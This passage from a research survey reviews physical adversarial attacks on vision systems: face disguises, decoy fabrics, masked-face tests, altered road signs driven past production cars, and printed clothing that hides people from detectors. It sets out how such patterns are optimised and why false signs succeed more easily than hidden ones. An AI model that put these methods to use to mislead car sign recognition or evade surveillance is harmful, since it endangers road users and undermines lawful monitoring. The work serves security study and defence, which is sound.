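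Most disguised people whom the software failed to identify were at risk of being mistaken for someone else, and these errors were unevenly distributed. In 2023, the software mistook white volunteers for one bearded Indian man 55 times when their faces were bare and about 950 times when they wore disguises. The volunteers recorded ten disguised clips for every bare one, so the rate per clip rose by only about 70 per cent. Still, someone whose face software easily confuses with others could receive many of the false matches caused by other people's disguises.

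### The halo hat and differences between groups

For white volunteers, the lit halo hat was the only disguise that worked better against the newer models. The best accuracy fell from 55 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2024. With the light off, the best accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent, so the effect came from the light rather than the hat. The researchers think the glare washes out the nose and the outline of a pale face.

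The figures don't support their further claim that the light had the opposite effect on black volunteers and made them easier to recognise. In 2023 the best accuracy for the Nigerian volunteers was 88 per cent with the hat off and 75 per cent with it on, a difference of one person in eight. In 2024 it was 100 per cent with the hat off and 88 per cent with it on. The light seems to have done little to disguise these volunteers.

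In 2023 the best configurations identified 100 per cent of the white volunteers, 89 per cent of the Indians and 88 per cent of the Nigerians when their faces were bare, missing one person in each of the two smaller groups. The lined snood reduced accuracy to 33 per cent for the Indians and 25 per cent for the Nigerians. In 2024 the best configurations identified 100 per cent of the Indians and 62 per cent of the Nigerians in that snood, but the fixed QMagFace configuration identified none of the Nigerians. With only eight Nigerians in the test, the result depended heavily on the choice of configuration.

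Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the newer software did better on the Indian volunteers than on the white ones because there were fewer Indians. Each white volunteer could be mistaken for 21 other white people on file, but each Indian for only eight other Indians. The results with the lined snood fit this explanation. Adding faces from Labelled Faces in the Wild, where most people are white, reduced accuracy by 42 points for white volunteers but only from 78 to 75 per cent for Indians. The results with goggles do not fit, since accuracy for Indians wearing them fell from 67 to 11 per cent.

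The groups differed in age and occupation as well as skin colour. The white volunteers were mostly the researchers' colleagues, aged from their twenties to their seventies, whereas the Indian and Nigerian volunteers were students between 25 and 35. The study is too small to separate the effects of these differences.

The researchers avoided commercial software, which they accept generally performs better, so that they could keep control of the videos. They used a high-quality webcam because the CCTV equipment available to them output only compressed video. Better software would presumably make the disguises less effective, and a worse camera would make them more effective, so the figures may be too high or too low for a real installation.

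### Make-up and decoys for an older detector

CV Dazzle, a set of bold make-up and hair designs, is an earlier example of work overtaken by a change in software. The artist Adam Harvey created it in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. According to his page on the project, he aimed the designs at Viola-Jones, a face detector widely used at the time.

Viola-Jones compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image. Eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks below them and the bridge of the nose between them. The detector runs a fixed series of such comparisons and rejects an area as soon as it fails a stage, so make-up that reverses one or two expected contrasts can hide a face. Neural networks learn from photographs that include shadows, odd angles and partly covered faces, and don't depend on the same short list of contrasts. Harvey made new designs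 in 2020 to work against neural networks, but by December 2021 he considered the tactic no longer relevant, according to HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021).

Harvey's later project, HyperFace, left the face unaltered and surrounded it with fabric bearing many arrangements of light and dark that Viola-Jones would detect as faces. The pattern was meant to lower the true face's score while "shifting confidence to the nearby false face regions", as Sophos quoted Harvey. McCoyd and Wagner (2016) showed in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* that such false faces are possible by making images that no human would consider a face but that Viola-Jones detected as one, even after the images were printed and photographed. Harvey states that HyperFace works only on Viola-Jones and does not make its wearer invisible.

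A more basic weakness of decoys is that software that processes every face it finds will still process the real one. The T-shirt Face Presentation Attack database (TFPA) was built to study impersonation, but it also shows how often detectors find the real face. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, eight people wore 100 shirts printed with realistic computer-generated faces, in front of a white wall. Three modern detectors found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of the 1,608 images. They also found the wearer's own face in at least 96 per cent of images in every pose except the one in which wearers covered their faces with their hands, where the rate fell to 8 per cent.

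The researchers cropped out the printed faces that the software had selected and gave them to one open and one commercial recogniser, which matched them to the intended identity more than 92 per cent of the time. That would matter at an unattended passport gate, but a person on a watchlist gains little from a second face on her shirt while her own is visible.

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, describe a simple way to detect the shirts. Their software draws one box around the body and another around each face, then measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the body. A printed face is at chest height, lower than a real one. This method separated every shirt image from 152 genuine ones, while the best earlier method, which looked only at the cropped face, had an error rate of about 12.5 per cent.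 The rule assumes only one person is in the picture. In a crowd, a child standing in front of a tall adult could trigger it unless the software first matched each face to its body.

### Face masks after March 2020

Harvey told HOLO that neural networks are "anti-fragile" and that attacking them makes them stronger, but this is true only if developers learn of the attack and train on it. Developers had a strong reason to train on masked faces in 2020, when much of the world began wearing face masks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the results.

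Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. They drew masks digitally on photographs taken at US border crossings and compared the altered images with the same travellers' unmasked application photographs. The match threshold allowed at most one false match per 100,000 comparisons between different people. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of travellers. With the largest mask, which hid about 70 per cent of the face, they failed to match about 5 per cent. Many other algorithms that worked well on bare faces failed to match 20 to 50 per cent.

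For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose raised the failure rate about tenfold, and one reaching nearly to the eyes raised it 36-fold. Black masks caused more failures than light-blue ones in most algorithms, and Ngan and colleagues could not identify why.

Four months later, the same team reported on 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25 per cent lower than before. Some developers had cut their rates by up to a factor of ten, and slides from NIST (2020) show one developer's rate falling from 43 to 5 per cent by July. The best algorithms failed on between 2.4 and 5 per cent of masked faces, which was about the best rate on bare faces in mid-2017. Other algorithms still failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked faces.

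Ngan and colleagues did not know which developers had designed their algorithms to handle masks, but such large improvements so quickly suggest that several had. This is better evidence of adaptation than the snood experiment, because it covers millions of photographs and the testers kept the threshold strict. NIST has continued the test, and Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports 263 submissions.

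The test also favoured the software. Travellers were mostly looking at the camera, and each algorithm only had to confirm a claimed identity, not search a watchlist. The digital masks were plain, so the results don't cover printed patterns. NIST also did not simulate covered eyes, which are most of what a mask leaves visible. Developers may find it harder to compensate for goggles than they did for masks.

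## Altered road signs tested on production cars

Most of the face experiments above ran on research software, but researchers can test altered road signs on production cars by renting one and driving it past them. Many cars read speed-limit and stop signs through a camera behind the windscreen and show the result on the dashboard. As the car approaches, the camera records the sign from changing distances and angles, much as a fixed camera records someone walking towards it. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether this movement made physical adversarial examples harmless.

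### The dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a car's movement largely defeats altered road signs. Earlier experimenters had mostly photographed their designs from one short distance. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the image and its angle shifts, so the detector receives different pixels in every frame. From far away, the pattern's fine detail is lost and the sign looks like an ordinary stop sign. A pattern might work over a few metres of the approach, but the car could still identify the sign correctly by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

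To test this, the researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, a YOLO detector found 29 per cent of the signs altered by the most effective method, compared with 65 per cent of unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27 and 28 per cent, but the detector found so few unaltered prints at that distance that the alterations had few detections left to prevent. The researchers also attached larger prints, still smaller than an actual sign, to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector clearly misread an altered sign in only two frames, as a sports ball.

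Lu and colleagues used three methods, none of which optimised a pattern for more than one view. They left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, replied that a designer can include the movement in the optimisation. They photographed real signs from many distances and angles, added simulated changes in brightness and position, and searched for black and white stickers that worked on average across all these views. This applies the averaging principle of Athalye and colleagues to a set of views that includes real photographs. A classifier labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away. In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. Stickers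 made for a second classifier worked in 87.5 per cent of frames. At rates like these, a majority vote across frames would also give the wrong answer.

The reply had a gap, because a classifier only labels a picture already cropped to the sign, and the researchers did the cropping by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the sceptics ran two ordinary detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping closely and resizing makes every sign fill the picture, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing.

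Two months later, some of the same sceptics built a sign that fooled a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised three patterns over frames from several videos. All three worked when digitally pasted into video, but only the most heavily altered one worked well in print. The detector Faster R-CNN found a bright version of this sign in 1 of 35 frames when there was a tree behind the sign, compared with 29 of 35 for a normal sign. It found the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames when the sign was seen at close range against the sky. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign worked only occasionally.

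In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then extended their method to detectors by also varying the sign's position and rotation in the scene. They designed a full-sign poster and a pair of stickers to fool YOLOv2, and filmed each from about nine metres away until the sign left the picture. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

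| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used in the design) | Indoors | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| YOLOv2 (used in the design) | Outdoors | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (not used) | Indoors | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (not used) | Outdoors | 40.2 | 18.9 |

By 2018, each side had proved partly right. Patterns made for a single view or a hand-cropped picture posed little threat to a detector, but patterns optimised over many views could hide a sign in most frames, at least from a detector the designer could inspect. YOLOv2 still found Eykholt and colleagues' signs in some frames, but they, like the other side, thought a real system would generally go by the majority. They left open how the signs would affect a complete car.

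### The first test on a production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics company, tried to make a car read one speed limit as another on a test track in the Negev desert. They had no access to the car's recognition model, so they computed signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car's model.

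The researchers expected few of the signs to transfer, so they filtered them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various distances and angles, and ran the pictures through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90 per cent of the views where it read the normal sign correctly. The researchers picked a final set from these by hand and printed it at full size.

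About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight. This is good evidence that a sign designed without access to a car's software can mislead it repeatedly. But the printed signs had already passed a demanding test, and an arbitrary sign from the original 1,500 would probably have done much worse. The figure is still relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can filter signs in the same way.

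The result also depends on what counts as success. The researchers recorded a failure if the car showed no speed limit, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. Someone trying to hide a sign would count this as a success. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the researchers counted these as successes even though the car had not read the wrong number.

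### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack.

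Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding signs from a detector. The first was the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The second came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which also measured success as a share of video frames. The third, from 2022, had reportedly worked on one unidentified commercial car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code. They computed each design twice, once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, using these detectors as surrogates (stand-ins) for the cars' unknown models. Five functions, three methods and two surrogates make 30 combinations.

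The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A hiding attempt succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign on every run. Of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign, 28 had no effect and two worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent on models not used to optimise the designs.

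The 51.6 per cent figure is an average of results counted by frame, whereas the 6.67 per cent figure is based on whole approaches to a sign. The drop is partly due to this stricter definition of success and partly due to the designs transferring badly to commercial models.

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that read both kinds of sign. One used the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, computed against Faster R-CNN. The original paper's transfer rate for stickers outdoors was only 18.9 per cent, yet this car never showed the stop sign. An attack with a low average transfer rate across models can therefore still succeed every time against one product. The other success used the method from *Seeing isn't Believing*, computed against YOLOv5. When the researchers swapped the surrogates, neither method worked on that car. The car also showed the altered speed-limit signs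 on every run. A designer without a matching car to test on would have no obvious way to choose the right combination of method and surrogate.

Three runs are too few to establish a success rate. A design that worked half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, and fail in all three equally often. But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, and several probably would have if many of the true rates were near 50%. The outcomes therefore seem to have been stable in that place and light. The test did not measure whether the cars would have braked.

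The low speed probably made the signs harder to hide. The cars started about 50 metres away, so each approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The extra time gave each car more chances to detect the sign, so some designs that failed on the roof might work on a road. But faster driving blurs the image, which could weaken the pattern.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too confident. To keep the cars anonymous, the researchers counted all sales by five brands, although they tested only four cars. They also assumed that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested.

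### Cars that store a sign after one detection

A feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation may partly explain the 28 failures. Once the car detects a sign, its software stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that point. They discovered this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, taking it away, waiting up to a minute and then driving past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. By contrast, trackers that link people across frames usually keep a lost path for a few seconds at most.

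The car without this memory also displayed all six altered stop signs it encountered, so memory cannot explain every failed attack, and poor transfer must explain some of them. The two successful combinations are more striking because the car that missed the stop sign in both did have the memory, so the stickers had to prevent a usable detection throughout the whole approach, three times in a row.

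Memory makes hiding a real sign much harder and planting a false one much easier. To hide a sign, the design must work at every moment when the car could store it. A false sign needs to register only once. Suppose that an approach contains $m$ such moments. If the real sign stays hidden at moment $j$ with probability $h_j$, and a false one registers with probability $a_j$, then for independent moments

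$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

The number of moments is $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. A car covering 30 metres at 30 mph has about ten moments if $t$ is 0.22 seconds.

With ten moments, a design that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time succeeds over the whole approach with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. A false sign with only a 10 per cent chance of working at each moment succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 0.65, which is nearly twice as high.

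The majority vote that both sides expected in 2017 would reverse this. If the car needed to detect a sign at six of the ten moments, the hiding design would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time and the false sign almost never. Similarly, if a watchlist camera raises an alert after a single match, someone dodging recognition must avoid a match in every frame, while someone impersonating another person needs only one. The system in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues required recognition in seven frames out of ten, which made dodging much easier.

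### Why real frames are not independent

The calculation treats each frame as independent, but neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same position and in the same light. If a pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. Success also varies with distance, so failures tend to cluster in one part of the car's approach. The same average success rate can therefore produce very different results over the whole approach.

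| How the ten moments are related | Hiding, 90% average | False sign, 10% average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 90% | 10% |
| One particular moment always differs from the other nine | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the hiding design works at every distance except one, where it always fails, so the car detects the real sign at some point on every approach and the hiding never succeeds overall. The false sign registers at only one distance, but it does so on every approach, so it always succeeds. The average over frames is unchanged.

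Wang and colleagues found this sort of clustering in research detectors. Their version of the 2018 stickers hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8 per cent. After allowing for sign memory, using a range of speeds and storage times, they calculated a success rate of 6.6 per cent for whole approaches. That calculation still treats frames within each stretch of road as independent. If neighbouring frames succeed or fail together, the true rate is higher, but the stickers' weakness at close range would keep it well below 56.8 per cent.

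The researchers also compared the hiding and false-sign designs from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Against the detector used in the design, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the false sign. But over whole approaches to the sign, hiding succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time and the false sign 87.6 per cent. On other detectors, the whole-approach rates were 12.4 and 64.2 per cent. These rates were calculated from research models, not measured in a production car, but they suggest that counting by frame can mislead designers and defenders about which attack is the greater concern.

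Misread signs, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, are harder to fit into this scheme. If the car keeps its first reading, the altered sign has to fool it at long range. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit sign has to fool the car just before the car passes it. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule cars follow.

### False signs on two newer test cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of false signs on production cars from two leading brands. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study. The signs were 60-centimetre posters intended to look like a logo or graffiti to people but like a stop sign or speed limit to the car. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs, so that a detection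 on one run could not carry over to the next. The false signs succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

Their results on research detectors show that a false sign can work even if it is often missed at long range. YOLOv4, which they had not used in the design, detected the false stop sign in only 17 per cent of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in every frame within 10 metres, so an approaching car would eventually detect it. At night, the detector used in the design recognised the sign in 47.8 per cent of frames overall. Ma and colleagues argue that the attack would still succeed on every approach against a system that remembers signs it has detected. In a driving simulator, the false sign caused an unnecessary emergency stop on every run.

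The gap between 97 per cent for false signs and 6.67 per cent for hidden ones is consistent with spatial memorisation, but memorisation may not explain all of it. Ma and colleagues designed their false signs with a newer method, and these signs transferred between research detectors much better than the older false signs they were compared with. They did not try to hide real signs from the same two cars, so their test cannot show how much of the gap comes from needing only one detection and how much comes from the better design.

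## Printed patches and clothing against person detectors

A pattern meant to hide a person has to cope with far more variation than one applied to a speed-limit sign. Speed-limit signs are flat, rigid and look much alike, while people differ in build, dress and posture, and their clothes fold as they move. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers progressed from a cardboard square held in front of the body to printed shirts and then to whole outfits. The newest designs can hide a wearer from a person detector in most video frames from a few metres away, but a change of distance, light or camera can remove much of the effect.

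### A printed board held in front of the body

In 2019, Thys and colleagues computed a pattern to fool YOLOv2 and printed it about 40 centimetres square, for a person to hold in front of the body. They tried patterns designed to lower the detector's score for the class "person", its objectness score, or the product of the two. Patterns that lowered the "person" score tended to make the detector report some other object instead, and one pattern designed to lower the product resembled a teddy bear. Lowering the objectness score alone worked best.

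The researchers pasted the patterns digitally onto photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4. It detected 26 per cent with the best pattern and 87 per cent with a square of random noise. Covering part of the body therefore hid about 13 per cent of people, and the computed colours hid about another 61 per cent.

As a demonstration, Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed board. They judged that it worked "quite well" but gave no success rate. The board's position seemed to matter a lot, probably because the computer had always pasted the pattern at the centre of the body during the search.

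### A T-shirt pattern that allows for folds

The same method did badly on cloth. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used Thys and colleagues' published code to compute a new pattern and printed it on a T-shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18 per cent of frames. A shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks, but the method had only allowed for changes to a flat picture, such as tilting, resizing and dimming.

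To measure the wrinkles, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it, in 40 short videos totalling 2,003 frames. Software located up to 128 points in each frame where the squares met. To compare two frames, the researchers marked four corners of the printed area by hand, and the software used these to correct for the change in viewpoint. It then paired each point with the nearest one in the other frame. Any remaining displacement showed how the cloth had bent.

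The points cover only part of the shirt, so the researchers filled in the rest with a smooth warp called a thin plate spline:

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert p-p_i\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

Here $p=(x,y)$ is any point on the shirt in the first frame, $\Delta(p)$ is how far it moves in the second, and the $p_i$ are the checkerboard points. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, while the sum bends it locally around each checkerboard point. The software fits one such formula for horizontal movement and another for vertical, choosing the numbers $a$ and $c$ so that the checkerboard points land as close as possible to where the camera recorded them.

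While searching for a pattern, the computer applied these warps at random, along with the usual changes in size, brightness and blur. Xu and colleagues also photographed 960 colours printed on a T-shirt and fitted a formula to predict how each digital colour would look on fabric.

They filmed the finished shirts with an iPhone X in 24 videos, 928 frames in all. Each video showed two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the shirt worked against YOLOv2.

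| Pattern | Digital test | Indoors | Outdoors | New people and places | Camera average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth warps | 48 | 39 | 36 | 34 | 37 |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth warps | 74 | 64 | 47 | 59 | 57 |

The middle row shows that the warps account for about half of the improvement on camera, 20 of 39 percentage points. The rest comes from other changes in the method, probably including better colour prediction.

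Xu and colleagues chose a smoother pattern over the one that worked best digitally. The best digital pattern, made with only a weak penalty on fine detail, succeeded in 82 per cent of digital frames but 51 per cent of camera frames. The smoother one succeeded in 74 per cent of digital frames and 57 per cent of camera frames.

Their figures also depend on a confidence threshold of 0.7, so a wearer whom YOLOv2 detected with 0.6 confidence counted as hidden. They chose 0.7 because the detector still found more than 97 per cent of people in ordinary clothes at that threshold. An operator might reasonably choose the same threshold, but at the 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used, the shirt's success rate would probably fall below 57 per cent.

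In further tests with five other volunteers, the shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and within about 20 degrees of facing the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where the body hid part of the pattern. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. At 1 to 2 metres, the shirt worked in 63 per cent of frames when the wearer was running on the spot, 53 per cent when crouching and 32 per cent when sitting. An arm across the chest could also defeat it. Busy surroundings mattered less, with success rates of 73 per cent in an office and 54 per cent at a crossroads.

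In digital tests, a pattern made for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN transferred poorly, working on the other detector in only 10 to 13 per cent of frames. Xu and colleagues then computed a single pattern for both, concentrating on whichever detector was harder to fool at that point in the search. This pattern succeeded in 47 per cent of frames against Faster R-CNN and 53 per cent against YOLOv2. A pattern that minimised the average across the two detectors succeeded in 32 per cent of frames against Faster R-CNN and 60 per cent against YOLOv2. Neither approach helps much against a detector that the designer has not included.

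### A texture that works from the front and back

When a person in a patterned shirt turns, the camera sees only part of the pattern. Repeating the pattern across the cloth does not solve this, because the camera then sees fragments of several copies. Hu, Huang and colleagues measured this loss of effectiveness in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. Pasting on the whole pattern by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 1 to 0.35, but using random pieces from a sheet of repeated copies lowered it only to 0.83.

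Hu and colleagues therefore made a texture in which any piece would work. They first trained a network to turn random numbers into patterned cloth, using the same local calculation at every point so that no part of the cloth mattered more than another. They then searched for the best repeating tile. At each step, the computer took a piece from a random position, often across the join between two copies, and adjusted the tile to make that piece more effective. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered the detector's average precision to 0.36, almost as low as the older pattern did when whole.

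A tailor made the printed cloth into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people in their twenties turned slowly on the spot, 2 metres from a camera fixed 1.38 metres above the ground, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Against YOLOv2, the dress succeeded 89 per cent of the time, the T-shirt 77 per cent and the skirt 29 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for clothes in random colours. Garments with more cloth in view did better, and all were weaker from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. The printed patterns of Thys and of Xu had almost no effect on average precision over a full turn, though both worked to some extent from the front.

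These success rates are averages over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. If YOLOv2 gives a wearer a score of 0.45 in every frame, it misses her at the five thresholds from 0.5 upwards and detects her at the other four, so her success rate is 56 per cent. A system with a threshold of 0.25 would detect her in every frame. The averages are useful for comparing garments but don't predict how often a particular system would miss someone.

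The texture method also worked against other detectors of the time, with success rates of 93 per cent against Faster R-CNN and 70 per cent against YOLOv3. Hu and colleagues halved the size of the images for YOLOv3, which may have helped the pattern, though the detector still found people wearing random colours. They acknowledge that a texture made for one detector does not transfer very well to another.

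### An outfit designed for a whole walk

Movement remains a problem even for designs that allow for folds. *3D invisible cloak* reports a success rate against YOLOv2 of 100 per cent when the wearer stood still but 77 per cent when the wearer moved. As with the road signs, a surveillance system may need only a few good frames to find someone, so a high average success rate across frames is not enough to hide the wearer.

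Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed a shirt, trousers and hat together and optimised them over entire simulated walks. They began with photographs of patterned clothes on sale and reduced each garment to six printable colours, so the results still look like plausible clothing. A simulator made the cloth swing and crease like fabrics ranging from light silk to denim. The researchers then combined the detector's scores for the frames of each walk as follows:

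$$L_{\text{walk}}=\sum_{t}w_tL_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}}$$

$L_t$ is the detector's confidence in frame $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that frame. $\gamma$ is set to 2, which gives more weight to frames in which the detector is more confident, so the search focuses on the frames where the wearer is most likely to be detected. For two frames scoring 0.1 and 0.9, the weights are 0.17 and 0.83 and the weighted total is 0.77, whereas the plain average is 0.5.

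For the camera test, the researchers recorded 48 clips of the outfit, each about three seconds long, indoors and outdoors and from 12 directions around the wearer. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high, like many surveillance cameras, and each walk started 3 metres from it. The confidence threshold was 0.3, which is much harder to evade than the 0.7 that Xu and colleagues used. The table gives the results against YOLOv3, the detector used to design the outfit. The clip counts are calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.

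| Version of the outfit | Frames in which it worked | Clips in which it worked throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 86% | 19 of 48 |
| Without the hat | 62% | 6 of 48 |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71% | 2 of 48 |
| Without the cloth simulation | 57% | 1 of 48 |

Optimising over the whole walk added only 15 percentage points to the per-frame success rate, but it raised the number of clips in which the wearer was never detected from two to 19. The detector still found the wearer at some point in the other 29 clips. Wearing the hat with the patterned shirt was also important, probably because detectors rely heavily on the head to find a person.

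The paper does not give the number of wearers, and it reports no clips of anyone in an ordinary shirt, trousers and hat. Seen from above, even a plain hat hides much of the head, so YOLOv3 may have missed some people regardless of the pattern. The comparisons between the four versions are more reliable than the 86 per cent figure on its own.

### Distance and light

In the main tests of the last two designs, the wearers stood or started only 2 to 3 metres from the camera. *AdvReal* (2025) compares several patterns at slightly different distances, on clothes made the same way. The researchers printed 14 copies of each pattern across a long-sleeved top and trousers, then photographed the wearers about 37 times at each distance. The detector was YOLOv5, released in 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent and includes T-SEA, a 2023 pattern designed to transfer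 between detectors, and two versions of AdvReal's own pattern.

| Pattern | Good light, 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light, 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 81 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 13 | 11 |
| Xu and colleagues | 81 | 73 | 8 | 100 | 28 | 14 |
| Hu and colleagues | 97 | 82 | 21 | 97 | 83 | 23 |
| T-SEA | 84 | 94 | 81 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| AdvReal, made for YOLOv2 | 81 | 93 | 97 | 94 | 94 | 34 |
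| AdvReal, made for YOLOv5 | 84 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

Hu and colleagues' texture succeeded almost every time at 2 metres but only 21 per cent of the time at 4 metres. YOLOv5 detected nearly everyone wearing Xu's pattern at 4 metres, so it had no general difficulty detecting people at that distance. AdvReal describes its patterns as robust to changes in distance and light, but the success rate of the version made for YOLOv2 fell from 97 to 34 per cent at 4 metres in poor light. The version made for YOLOv5 remained effective, but a designer must know which detector the camera uses to make such a version.

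*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a similar decline in the patches' effectiveness over a longer range. The researchers photographed 30 printed patterns with an iPhone 16 Pro from up to 9 metres away, at many angles and five light levels. The detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased.

Geometry explains much of this. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 8 metres of the scene at a distance of 4 metres, a 40-centimetre pattern spans 96 pixels. At 40 metres, the image covers 80 metres and the pattern spans about 10 pixels. If the detector first shrinks the image to a width of 416 pixels, the pattern spans 21 pixels at 4 metres and only two at 40 metres. In the shrunken image, a wearer 40 metres away is only about nine pixels tall, so the detector would probably miss her even without the pattern.

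Between these extremes, there is a range in which a detector can still find people but has lost the pattern's detail. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), found that earlier designers had simulated this range badly by simply shrinking the pattern. A real camera also blurs the scene before sampling it, to avoid false stripes, and then sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast. Haze shifts colours towards that of the sky:

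$$I_d=I\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the colour of the cloth, $S$ is the colour of the sky, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is a number that increases with haze. In clear air the colour shifts only slightly over 40 metres, so blur and filtering probably matter more on most streets.

Cheng and colleagues printed pictures, photographed them at different distances and used the photographs to fit a simulator with 15 adjustable numbers. A distant camera records only the broad shapes in a pattern, and with the more realistic simulation they found that the shapes that worked best far away were not the ones that worked best nearby. They therefore first found broad shapes for long range, then added fine detail for short range while keeping the broad shapes nearly fixed. In physical tests with five people, the resulting patterns worked at varying distances against YOLOv5 and two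 other detectors. The researchers did not try to fool detectors beyond about 41 metres, because the detectors could not reliably find ordinary pedestrians farther away.

### The camera's own processing

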